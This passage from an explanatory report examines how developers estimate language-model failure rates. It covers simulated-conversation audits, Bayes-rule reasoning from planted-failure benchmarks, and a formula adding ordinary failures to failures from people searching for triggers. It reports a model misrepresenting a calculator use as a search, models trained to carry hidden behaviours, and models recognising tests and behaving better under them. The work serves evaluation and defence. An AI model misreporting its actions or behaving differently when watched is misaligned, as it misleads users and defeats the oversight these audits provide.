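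The simulation did less well when compared with the simple assumption that rates would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories and was no more accurate on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed, which favours that assumption. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed noticeably.

The researchers also ran an automated audit of the simulated conversations to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have caught what they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. This was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations from that period. But they ran the test retrospectively, and OpenAI describes calculator hacking as the most frequent of the misaligned behaviours it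 measured, so the result shows little about whether the audit would catch a rare one.

Finding the behaviour didn't make its frequency easy to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulation and the real service. Such errors may be fixable, but a developer wouldn't know before release which forecast was wrong.

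An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. Their calculation depends on the audit detecting every kind that appears at least ten times. At the 0.003% rate, they would expect a kind to appear 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of it appearing fewer than ten times. If there are up to ten unknown kinds, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%. If the audit sometimes overlooks kinds that appear ten or more times, the true limit is higher.

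One way to check that assumption is to plant failures and see how many an audit finds. *AuditBench* (2026) does this with models that its creators trained to have hidden behaviours. The results can be used in Bayes' rule. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some hidden failure. If the audit finds 80% of planted failures and reports nothing, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

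If it finds only 20% of them, the chance falls to 44%, so the same clean report is much weaker evidence. Planted failures may also be easier to find than real ones. *AuditBench* reports an unplanted flaw in which some of its models wrote the user's next message after their own. It appeared in a fifth of the sampled transcripts, and fixing it meant retraining the affected models and repeating the experiments.

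A clean report is also less reliable if the model can tell that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. A patient may also know they are in a drug trial, but they can't choose to stop a hidden susceptibility from showing.

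Simulated conversations tend to miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At 50 million messages a day, that could still mean up to 250 cases. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore regards deliberate attacks and other targeted tests as necessary alongside simulation.

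Independent testers have less data because they can't see private conversations. OpenAI tried the simulation on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This result is useful to independent testers, although old chats are probably a poor guide to how agents will behave.

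### Adding the two kinds of failure

A developer needs both kinds of test because a deployed model has both kinds of failure. The simplest combined estimate is

expected failures = inputs × μ + searchers × chance of success × uses per success

The first term covers ordinary use, and blind sampling or simulation can supply the rate. As before, μ × q replaces μ when triggers don't always cause misbehaviour. For agents, the inputs are attempts, not tasks.

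The second term covers people who look for failures. Their chance of success depends on how much effort they make, and effort-to-breach measures this relationship. The developer can estimate that chance by attacking the model with the same effort. The last factor is the number of failures that result from each successful searcher, including those caused by people who copy the trigger.

The table applies the formula to one model under two sets of assumptions. The figures are invented, except for the 2% chance of success, which is roughly the attackers' success rate against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in the Gray Swan test.

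| | Few searchers, little copying | Many searchers, much copying |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per year | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Natural rate (μ) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| **Failures in ordinary use** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Searchers per year | 500 | 50,000 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 2% | 2% |
| Uses per success | 5 | 500 |
| **Failures from searchers** | **50** | **500,000** |
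| Searchers' share of all failures | 5% | 99.8% |

The first column might describe an assistant that a company offers only to its own staff, who gain little by misusing it. The second might describe a public service where a working trigger is worth money and spreads quickly. Both use the same model, with the same results on every test before release.

The developer should spend money differently in the two cases. Making natural failures ten times rarer cuts the total in the first column from 1,050 to 150, but the total in the second only from 501,000 to 500,100. Making searchers ten times less likely to succeed barely changes the first total but cuts the second to 51,000. Blocking copied triggers sooner, so that each success leads to 50 uses instead of 500, would have the same effect on the second total.

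The formula has three weaknesses. If many searchers find the same trigger, their uses overlap, and a developer who counts all the copies under each searcher will count the same failures several times. The developer also estimates the chance of success from its own attacks, so the estimate leaves out methods it didn't think of. Finally, the total gives every failure the same weight, although a searcher may choose the one that does the most damage.

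The number of searchers and the amount of copying are the hardest figures to know before release. If each could be ten times higher or lower than in the table, the total in the second column could be anywhere from 6,000 to 50 million, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. But searchers would still cause most of the failures even at the bottom of that range, so the developer would know where to spend money. In the first column, the searchers' failures could be anywhere from less than one to 5,000. At the top of that range they would outnumber the 1,000 natural failures, so a developer who had worked only on the natural rate would have worked on the smaller problem.
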